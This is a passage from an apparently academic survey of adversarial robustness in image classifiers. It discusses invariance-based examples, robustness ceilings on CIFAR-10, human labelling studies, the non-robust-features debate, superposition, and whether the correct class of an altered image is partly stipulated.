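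|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which turns pixels black or white | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two defended classifiers have much better robust accuracy but agree with people much less often. Each agreement figure probably comes from a few dozen images, so small differences between the figures mean little. But all five defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the undefended network on every set of altered digits. The undefended network also did poorly, missing two thirds of the new digits at a budget of 0.3.

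In a series of classifiers trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even those trained with very small budgets agreed less often than the undefended classifier. This side effect extended to changes larger than the training budget, where the training gave little protection. A classifier trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4, whereas one trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than the undefended classifier on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

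### A valid proof of a wrong answer

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with robustness certificates for 87% of the test images at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. Each certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the labelled digit for every alteration of an image within the budget.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 of their automated images at that budget. It gave the original label on 96% of them, as the certificates would suggest, but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). People had read 37 of the images as a new digit, so a classifier that always gave the original label would also score 63%. On the 50 handmade images, the certified classifier agreed with people on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

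The proof is still valid. It shows that h(x′) = y for every permitted x′, where y is the original label, but not that c(x′) = y. If people see a different digit in x′, the certificate guarantees an error, because it ensures that the classifier still outputs the original digit.

If the handmade images are typical, a person with an image editor could turn 88% of the test images into another digit within the budget. At least 75% of the test images would then be both certified and alterable in this way, since 87 + 88 − 100 = 75. The certified classifier's accuracy under the error-region definition could therefore be no higher than 25%. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on the 88% of images that could be altered, so its robust accuracy under the usual definition could be no higher than 12%. These figures are rough because they come from 50 images edited by one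 person, but the gap between 12% and 87% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

### Why ordinary test data hide the problem

The certified MNIST classifier does well on ordinary test images even though it ignores changes people can see. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way datasets are made. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and each was written to be recognisable. Images halfway between an 8 and a 3 hardly ever occur, so getting them wrong barely affects a classifier's accuracy. Even an infinitely large dataset collected in the same way might not contain them.

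Such a classifier must still rely on some pattern in the data to predict the right digit. They call this an overly robust feature, meaning one that predicts the class in the dataset and is hard for an attacker to change, but doesn't determine the class for people. One example is the number of bright pixels. It is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and it survives L-infinity changes of 0.4, though it is presumably a poor clue in handwriting generally.

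An artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1, makes the idea precise. The first feature of each input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second feature is +1 or −1. Its sign matches the class barely more than half the time in the world at large, but about 95% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. (The exact figure depends on a parameter of the model.) A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore about 95% accurate on the dataset. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.99 cannot change its answer, because moving the second feature from 1 to 0.01 leaves the sign the same. But the same attacker can move the first feature from 0.5 to −0.49, which reverses the true class. The classifier's robust accuracy is about 95% when measured against the dataset's labels, but the attacker can make its answer differ from the true class on every input.

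A possible remedy is to vary the misleading features during training so that the classifier cannot rely on them. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits, then trained classifiers on adversarially altered versions of them. This made high robust accuracy harder to reach at large budgets, as expected if those budgets allow changes that alter a digit's class. The classifiers agreed with people more often than before, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

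### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations. They expected the same trade-off to appear on other tasks once developers could train strongly robust classifiers for them. MNIST also suits their method unusually well because a few strokes can turn one digit into another, and the nearest image of another class is often quite close in pixel distance.

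For photographs, the evidence comes from other researchers' results, all with perturbation budgets above the usual ones. One group made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, with an L-infinity change of 16/255. On CIFAR-10, another group reliably misled human labellers with changes of 25/255, and a third group could blend one class into another at 32/255. Some developers were already training CIFAR-10 classifiers at 32/255. The standard budget of 8/255 is much smaller, so these results don't settle whether changes allowed by the standard benchmark also alter what people see.

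### The 90% ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the standard budget of 8/255 while asking how far larger networks and more training data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the loss L that resulted:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. For training images of perfect quality, they estimated E at 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching even that level would be impractical, because they estimated that it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best classifier.

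The 90% plateau is a long extrapolation from classifiers that reached at most 74% accuracy, and it depends on the formula used. An alternative formula gave E = 0.52, or about 87% accuracy by the paper's conversion from loss.

To find out why the formula predicts a limit below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best classifier. Three members of the team labelled all of the altered images in a web application, at home or in the office, over several days. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and said whether their confidence was low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the altered images, and its answer matched the original label for 44% of them.

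On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would have been right about all 7,371 images that the classifier labeled correctly despite the attack, and so estimated human accuracy on the full test set at 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels is based on this estimate.

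They also counted such images directly. They called an altered image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most judges gave the same wrong class as the classifier. The published examples include cats, deer and horses that now look like other animals. The other invalid images no longer clearly showed any class.

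The classifier's score of 73.71% is 26 points below 100%, but 17 points below the estimated human score of about 90%, or 81% of that score. If the human estimate is the ceiling, an average person would also fail in more than a third of the cases counted as the classifier's failures.

The ceiling's reliability is less clear. The panel was small and unusual, consisting of three colleagues who know the dataset. They had no "none of these" option, so they had to guess when they couldn't recognise anything, and some guesses were right by chance. Some of their errors were also unrelated to the attack. Their accuracy on the altered images was on average 25% lower than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they misnamed roughly 11% to 15% of the unaltered images. Those errors alone would lower accuracy on the full test set by three or four points, so the alterations probably account for about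 six of the missing ten points.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. People do not recognise every CIFAR-10 photograph even without an attack, and AutoAttack searched only for alterations to those images that would change the classifier's answer. Other alterations within the budget might have changed what people saw. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't describe how people would perform on images altered specifically to fool them.

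The altered images also came from attacks on a single, unusually robust classifier. An attack often has to change something people can see to change such a classifier's answer. Attacks on a weaker classifier may succeed with meaningless static, and far fewer of the resulting images would be invalid. The 90% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to every entry on the leaderboard.

The 90% figure isn't a strict upper limit on scores either, because a classifier could exceed it by keeping the original answer even when the image has come to look like something else, as the certified MNIST classifier does. It would then agree less with people. Adversarial training may already push classifiers in this direction. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the weaker attack used in training, and the classifier is still trained to answer "horse". This observation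 is preliminary, and they did not measure how common such training images are.

They propose removing invalid images from the test set. On the remaining 9,273 images, their classifier's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and the estimate for people is 96.46%. However, AutoAttack produces different images for every classifier, so a panel would have to check each new classifier's images to keep the comparison fair. Removing invalid images also doesn't help find invariance-based examples, which ordinary attacks discard.

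### Distances that match perception

Another remedy is to keep the budget but measure it with a distance that better matches human perception. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any of the usual distances match it. They surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 heavily cited ones used pixel norms, such as L0, L2 and L-infinity. Most of these papers offered no evidence that the norms match human perception.

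In their experiment, people looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration step by step until they could just notice it. The experiment used ten kinds of alteration for each photograph. Sixty-eight people took part through Mechanical Turk, and 42 passed all the attention checks.

Sen and colleagues could test every pixel norm at once because they compared alterations that all changed 288 pixel values but in different places, such as scattered dots, a small box in the centre, or the area around the animal's eyes. An alteration that changes s values by the same amount a has size a · s^(1/p) under the p-norm. If two alterations change the same number of values, they therefore have equal size exactly when a is equal, whatever p is. If any pixel norm matched human perception, people should notice both alterations at the same value of a.

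They concluded that no pixel norm fits human perception. Three alternatives also failed to fit it: earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other; structural similarity, a standard measure of image quality; and the distance between two images inside a neural network. The closest fit was the pixel norm with p = 3, which attacks rarely use.

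The experiment used only three photographs, and it measured when people notice a change. The label-preservation assumption is about when a change alters the class, which takes a much larger change. People can see plenty of noise on a panda and still call it a panda. A distance that matched the threshold of noticing would give a budget that is safe but stricter than necessary.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi developed the neural-network approach further in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They limited attacks by a distance computed from a network's internal activations and trained classifiers against those attacks. The classifiers also resisted several kinds of alteration that were not used in training. The lemma about aligned distances still applies, though. If the network ignores a difference between two images, the distance between them will be small even when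 that difference matters to people.

### Asking people about each attack

Some attackers drop the pixel budget. They recolour a wall, change a texture, or have an image generator redraw the scene, and claim that the result still looks natural. Without a budget, there is no general reason to believe that the correct class is unchanged, so evaluators have to ask people what they see.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for doing this. It counts an unrestricted attack as successful if most people give the altered image the same class as the original, the classifier gives it a different class, and people rate it as about as authentic as real images. The correct class of the altered image therefore comes from people's answers to that image.

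They applied the procedure to six published attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. After checks of colour vision and comprehension, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference between the altered images and real photographs would not have shown that they look the same. An attack passes this test only if the data show that the two groups' average ratings differ by less than 0.2. All six attacks failed by a wide margin. The least noticeable attack averaged −0.52, compared with +0.59 for real photographs in the same experiment, and fooled the classifier on only 8% of the images. The most noticeable averaged −1.69 and fooled it on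 92%.

The participants rated how modified each picture looked but did not say what it showed, so the study tests the condition about authenticity but not the one about class. This matters most for the ACA attack, which the researchers describe as producing an entirely new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

A full study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues looked for cheaper substitutes. They compared 15 automatic measures of image quality with the human ratings. The best measure's correlation with those ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o could rate every image for about five dollars. It detected most of the altered images from four attacks, but only 29% of those from the attack people found hardest to spot.

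In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) checked the label-preservation assumption with human participants. They laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs, at up to about half opacity, and asked six people which of ten classes each photograph showed. The participants had no time limit, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every opacity. The original labels were therefore still right for most of these photographs, and it was reasonable to count the classifiers' wrong answers as errors. The check covered only 25 photographs at each opacity and one type of pattern, so a tester using a different pattern would need to repeat it.

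### Large changes that classifiers ignore

One way a classifier can be too invariant is to keep its answer when a change within the budget alters the correct class. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studies changes far larger than any normal budget allows. He reverses the usual attack by requiring the altered image to be at least a certain distance from the original, while lowering the classifier's loss on the original label so that its answer stays the same. Borji first described such images in 2022, and Nie and colleagues extended the method to larger ImageNet classifiers in 2025. Neither paper measured how well people recognise the images.

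In a pilot study in Borji's 2026 paper, five people labelled altered CIFAR-10 images and could choose "cannot tell". At an L2 distance of 2.5, five times the usual budget, they were right 88% of the time, about as often as on unaltered images. Their accuracy fell to 63% at a distance of 5 and to 8% at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" on 83% of trials. The classifier gave the original answer on every image, with almost 100% confidence.

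Most of these images are not invariance-based adversarial examples as Tramèr and colleagues define them. People see nothing in them, so the oracle's answer would be "none" rather than a different class. Borji calls the classifier's answers correct, but they are correct only if the original label still applies to a picture that has become coloured noise.

The pilot collected only 12 to 23 answers at each distance. It also can't show whether the attack's specific pattern matters to people, because their accuracy fell about as much when Borji added random noise of the same size. To test this, he relies mainly on other classifiers as stand-ins for people. A second network still recognised 49% of the altered images at a distance of 16, but only about 15% of those with random noise, so the attack left some usable information in the images.

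The images are also specific to the network that the attack used. In tests on ImageNet photographs, a second network kept the original answer for about 10% of the images at a moderate distance and for almost none at larger distances.

Adversarial training did not protect against this attack. Borji attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy, and at the largest distance its original prediction stayed the same for every image, as did the undefended classifier's.

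## Predictive patterns that people do not see

Some classifiers ignore changes that people can see. The panda shows the opposite, more familiar problem, in which a pattern that nobody could see changed the classifier's answer. At first, researchers tended to treat such patterns as noise that classifiers had wrongly learned to respond to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these patterns are real regularities that also occur in ordinary photographs and help predict their labels.

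### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They use two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 over the data. They then define three terms:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ. Its sign then tends to match the label.
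- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is at least γ. It still tends to match the label after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first is the label y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second is 0.1 · y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two numbers predict the label equally well, each with a usefulness of 0.71 after rescaling. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.2 lowers the usefulness of the first to 0.57 and that of the second to −0.71.

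The most accurate classifier for these data weights the second number ten times as heavily as the first to make up for its smaller scale. Ilyas and colleagues analyse similar data and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. To the attacker, a change of 0.2 is the same size in either number, but relative to the noise it is 0.2 standard deviations in the first and 2 in the second. In their model, adversarial training makes a classifier behave as if every number were noisier than it is. This reduces the weight on the second number the most and gives up some useful information.

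Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss. (The overly robust features of the MNIST classifiers have a different flaw: an attacker can't easily change them, but they don't determine the class.)

### Training on images reduced to robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should produce a robust classifier without adversarial training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier as a filter. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random. They altered that image over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same values as x in the last layer before the classifier's output, and gave it x's label. The new image keeps what the robust classifier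 uses in x. Any other patterns come from the random starting image, so they shouldn't predict the label.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier as the filter.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, unaltered | Under attack, L2 0.25 | Under attack, L2 0.5 |
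|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, filtered by the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, filtered by the ordinary classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered that accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so the gain is probably not due to the attack being too weak. The network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the filtered images differ from ordinary photographs. Its accuracy under the weaker attack was 62% on filtered images it had not seen in training.

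The control images tended to look like the random starting image, so many of their labels would seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to teach a classifier. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
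2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Alter the image within an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the classifier give the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier on the altered images and test it on ordinary images with their ordinary labels.

One version used random target classes. The other always used the next class on the list, so images of cats were labelled "deer" and images of dogs were labelled "frog". To people, every training image labelled "deer" in this second version looked like a cat.

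With random targets, the new classifier was right on 63.3% of ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. With next-class targets, it was right on 43.7%. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and obtained 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

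The next-class version is more revealing because a classifier that relied on what people see would learn to call cats "deer" and would be wrong on nearly every ordinary test image. The new classifier instead gave the correct label far more often than the next label on the list, which it gave for only 16.2% of the images. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to make the alterations, the new classifier gave the correct label for 5.8% of images and the next label for 65.5%. This is presumably because attacks on a robust classifier add few predictive patterns that people can't see.

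These results imply that the patterns added by the ordinary attack also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. If the patterns had been quirks of the original classifier, the new one would have learned patterns that ordinary test images don't contain.

Non-robust features may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. If networks learn the same features from the same kind of data, an attack on those features works on all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class data. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

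The experiment doesn't show that the invisible patterns carry information that the visible content lacks, so it doesn't settle whether these patterns violate Suggala and colleagues' condition that no classifier predicts the labels better than human vision does.

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a phenomenon that depends on human standards. Training a network only for accuracy does not favour ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Non-robust features are fragile under a measure of similarity that people chose, and nothing in the labelled data marks them as wrong to use. Developers who want a classifier to rely on the patterns that people use therefore have to build that preference into the training, as adversarial training partly does.

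### The Distill discussion

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One comment describes a weakness in the version with random targets. An attack also moves robust features slightly towards the target class. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them before the attack. Afterwards, it averages +0.1 on images labelled "cat" and −0.1 on images labelled "dog". A network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from this small shift.

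Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images, so robust features explain at least part of that result. After training on the next-class images, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The robust features in those images still strongly indicate the old class, and a small change can't reverse them. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the next-class version.

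Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no such features. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an "airplane" may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky, and blue really does help to predict the class. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers f₁ to f₁₀ on the same data and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

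L(f(x′), t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ(x′), y).

Here f is the classifier under attack, t is the target class and y is the original label. The altered image has to make f predict t while the other ten classifiers still predict y. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Trained on relabelled images: gives correct label | Trained on relabelled images: gives next label |
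|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack almost always fools the network it targets but rarely fools others. A classifier trained on the resulting images learns the patterns people see in them, so it calls ordinary cats "deer". The table also qualifies the original result, because even with the standard attack, the new classifier gave the next label more often than the correct one. With L2 attacks, it gave the correct label slightly more often, at 33.2% against 27.3%. How much a network relies on the invisible patterns rather than the visible ones therefore depends on the details of the experiment.

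Nakkiran also built a task in which every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer to almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Overfitting caused the first network's vulnerability, since the task contains no fragile pattern worth learning.

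Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing overfitting and other faults in networks therefore wouldn't be enough to make classifiers robust. This claim is weaker than "not bugs" in their paper's title suggests, and it is compatible with Nakkiran's results. They added that his adversarial examples support their account of why attacks transfer between networks, because a new network learns nothing useful from the examples that don't fool other networks.

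Nakkiran's objection to the definitions is harder to answer. He points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. The two differ only on inputs that never occur naturally but are within the attacker's reach. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset by finding them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions don't fully capture the intuitive idea, and they rely on the experiments instead. If the predictive part of a feature were robust, the next-class attack could not reverse it, so the new classifier would learn to associate it with the wrong label.

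Eric Wallace suggested in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the new classifier is copying the old one, which supplies all the new labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, so the new one can't be recovering the old one's parameters. It could be copying the features that the old one uses, but it would then classify ordinary photographs correctly only if those features predict the correct labels. Nakkiran's images also have the labels that the old classifier gives them, yet training on them doesn't reproduce the old classifier.

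### Learning without labels

All these experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn from images without labels. It considered three such methods: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to represent two versions of the same image similarly; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

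Non-robust features were of little use under these methods, while robust features and the features of ordinary images transferred well. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This counts against treating the patterns as general properties of the objects in the photographs, but it doesn't refute the relabelling experiment, which was about predicting labels.

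They also found that networks trained on robust features without labels were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack. So although filtering the training images gave Ilyas and colleagues a partly robust classifier, it does not reliably produce robustness under other learning methods.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features without overlap, or 100 if each feature is a direction that overlaps slightly with others. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

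When feature i is active with strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, it also falsely activates feature j by aᵢ times their overlap ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩. Networks learn thresholds that suppress these small errors on ordinary images, but an attacker can make the errors add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, activating each at strength 0.05 adds 0.01 per feature to the target's activation, or 1 in total. The attack would look like static to people because it combines many unrelated features.

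Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared one direction with opposite signs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, an attack with many steps raised the average number of active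 features from 126 to 351, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

The evidence from the artificial networks is stronger because the researchers could change superposition and see how robustness changed. They acknowledge that they could not do this with the ImageNet classifiers, so they cannot say how much superposition contributes to real adversarial examples. The superposition account also overlaps with the account based on non-robust features, because adversarially trained networks may be easier to reconstruct after discarding non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict.

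Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling result occurs because an attack activates combinations of useful features through their overlaps, and a new network can learn those features from the altered images. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the pattern that activates these useful features is partly a by-product of how the network stores them.

### Signal, noise or artefact

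The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already proposed that some of these patterns might be by-products that still carry information. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he calls such patterns artefacts and distinguishes them from both random noise and real properties of the things in an image.

His main example is lens flare, the streaks and spots that a bright light can leave on a photograph. A flare gives information about where the light source is and how strong it is. But the streaks are not in the scene itself, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light. People who know how flares arise can use this information safely, while someone who doesn't might mistake the flare for an object.

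Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest. But the aura was not a property of the forest, and preventing it with medicine would not have changed the trees.

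Non-robust features might be artefacts of this kind, or they might be real properties that human eyes miss. Some birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. A model could use either kind of feature to classify test images accurately, so high accuracy doesn't show which kind it is using. Whether a feature counts as an artefact can also depend on what the image is for, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately as part of the picture.

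Buckner suggests comparing many learning methods, since a pattern that they all find is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs pick up the same non-robust features, but Li and colleagues found that these features are of little use to methods that learn without labels. The features may be an artefact of supervised learning, or the other methods may miss something real.

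### Goodman's riddle

Buckner connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds after t. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because the word is established in their practice.

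W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped human perception to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the properties that stand out to them, but doesn't show that other properties are useless for prediction. Neural networks don't share that evolutionary history and may start from different properties.

The labels in an image dataset are similarly consistent with more than one rule. In ordinary photographs, the visible form of a deer and the invisible pattern that predicts "deer" usually occur together, so a classifier can learn either. An altered image can contain one without the other, much as, after time t, an object can be green without being grue. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which two bits are always equal in the data.

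Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore can't establish what a label means. The students who checked CIFAR-10 would have removed a picture of a cat from the deer folder regardless of any invisible pattern in it. If "deer" means what those students meant by it, the altered cats in the relabelling experiment are still cats, even though they contain a pattern that helps predict "deer" elsewhere. They would still be cats if the pattern were a real property of deer photographs rather than an artefact, because a pattern can predict a label without being what the label means.

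## How far the correct class is a stipulation

An evaluator who still counts a photograph of a cat as a cat after an attack has added an invisible pattern has decided how old labels apply to new images. The following argument is a reconstruction, since no single source states it in full. It concludes that such decisions partly determine which class is correct:

1. A robustness score needs a correct class for every altered image.
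2. Nobody has labelled those images.
3. The existing labels fit more than one rule for extending them to altered images.
4. The evaluator picks the rule.

Therefore, the correct class of an altered image is partly a stipulation, something the evaluator lays down rather than discovers.

Elsayed and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, which comes close to premise 1 because a mistake requires a standard. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) supports premises 2 and 4. It explains that asking people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive. Researchers instead copy the labels of nearby images and choose a budget within which they expect the class to stay the same. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher* (Ma and Ying, 2020) supports premise 3. None of these researchers draws the conclusion, and Goodfellow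 holds a view that conflicts with its stronger readings.

### Objections to the premises

Against premise 1, some measures of stability don't use a correct class at all. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, divide the change in a system's output by the change in its input:

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′).

Here D_out and D_in are distances between outputs and between inputs. Henderson and colleagues developed the measure for text, where a small edit can change the right answer, for example by changing a lukewarm film review from positive to negative. In one test on film reviews, the average gain was 0.85 between ordinary texts and 13.75 for attacked ones, although the second figure is very uncertain. They acknowledge that a high gain doesn't by itself prove a mistake. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a gain of zero, so a low gain doesn't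 prove success either. Premise 1 is therefore true of scores that count errors, such as robust accuracy, but not of every measure of stability.

Premise 1 may also demand too much, because some altered images no longer show anything recognisable. Ma and Ying define robustness relative to a "teacher" that assigns the classes, which can be a person, a physical process or another program. The teacher may answer "uncertain", and a classifier is robust if it agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is certain. The evaluator then needs no correct class for the uncertain inputs, but has to specify which inputs are uncertain. In one example, Ma and Ying treat a neural network teacher as certain when it gives one of two classes a probability above 0.99. A cut-off of 0.9 would require a correct class for more inputs.

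Premise 2 is too strong, because researchers have collected some labels for altered images. Zimmerli and colleagues asked people to name what attacked photographs showed, and Fazlija and colleagues set out a procedure for collecting judgments on attacks that have no budget. Researchers run similar checks outside image classification. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests programs that grade step-by-step reasoning, had three experts examine 500 altered chains of reasoning without knowing how each had been altered. When the alteration padded the reasoning with extra steps, the final answer stayed the same 99.2% of the time. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, had annotators check 200 altered items for each type of alteration. They judged whether each question could still be answered before choosing an answer, so they didn't have to guess when an item was meaningless.

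Such checks support claims about typical alterations. If a panel finds no changed class among 500 altered images, the true rate for images made in the same way is probably below 0.6%. But an attacker can search for exceptions, which no panel can rule out by sampling. A weaker version of premise 2 still holds: people have labelled only a tiny sample of the images that a budget permits.

Ma and Ying illustrate premise 3 with inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The teacher labels an input A if x₁ is at least 0.5, B if x₁ is at most −0.5, and "uncertain" in between, whatever the value of x₂. In the training data, however, the two numbers are either both between 0.5 and 1 or both between −1 and −0.5. A classifier trained to find the widest gap between the classes will use the sum x₁ + x₂, with A for a positive sum and B for a negative one. Both rules fit every training label, but they disagree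 about the input (0.6, −0.9), which is A by the teacher's rule and B by the classifier's.

One could object that this is a problem for the classifier and not for the evaluator. The teacher has a definite rule, so an evaluator who knows it doesn't have to choose the correct class. The labels in image datasets are also words with established meanings. People used the word "panda" long before ImageNet existed, and any ordinary speaker would still apply it to a photograph of a panda with some faint static added.

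The objection succeeds for the panda, but everyday meaning gives little guidance for images unlike anything people normally name, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. People can also mean different things by the same name. For example, "8" can mean the digit somebody wrote or the digit readers see. Researchers using unaltered MNIST images rarely have to say which they mean, because the two are nearly always the same.

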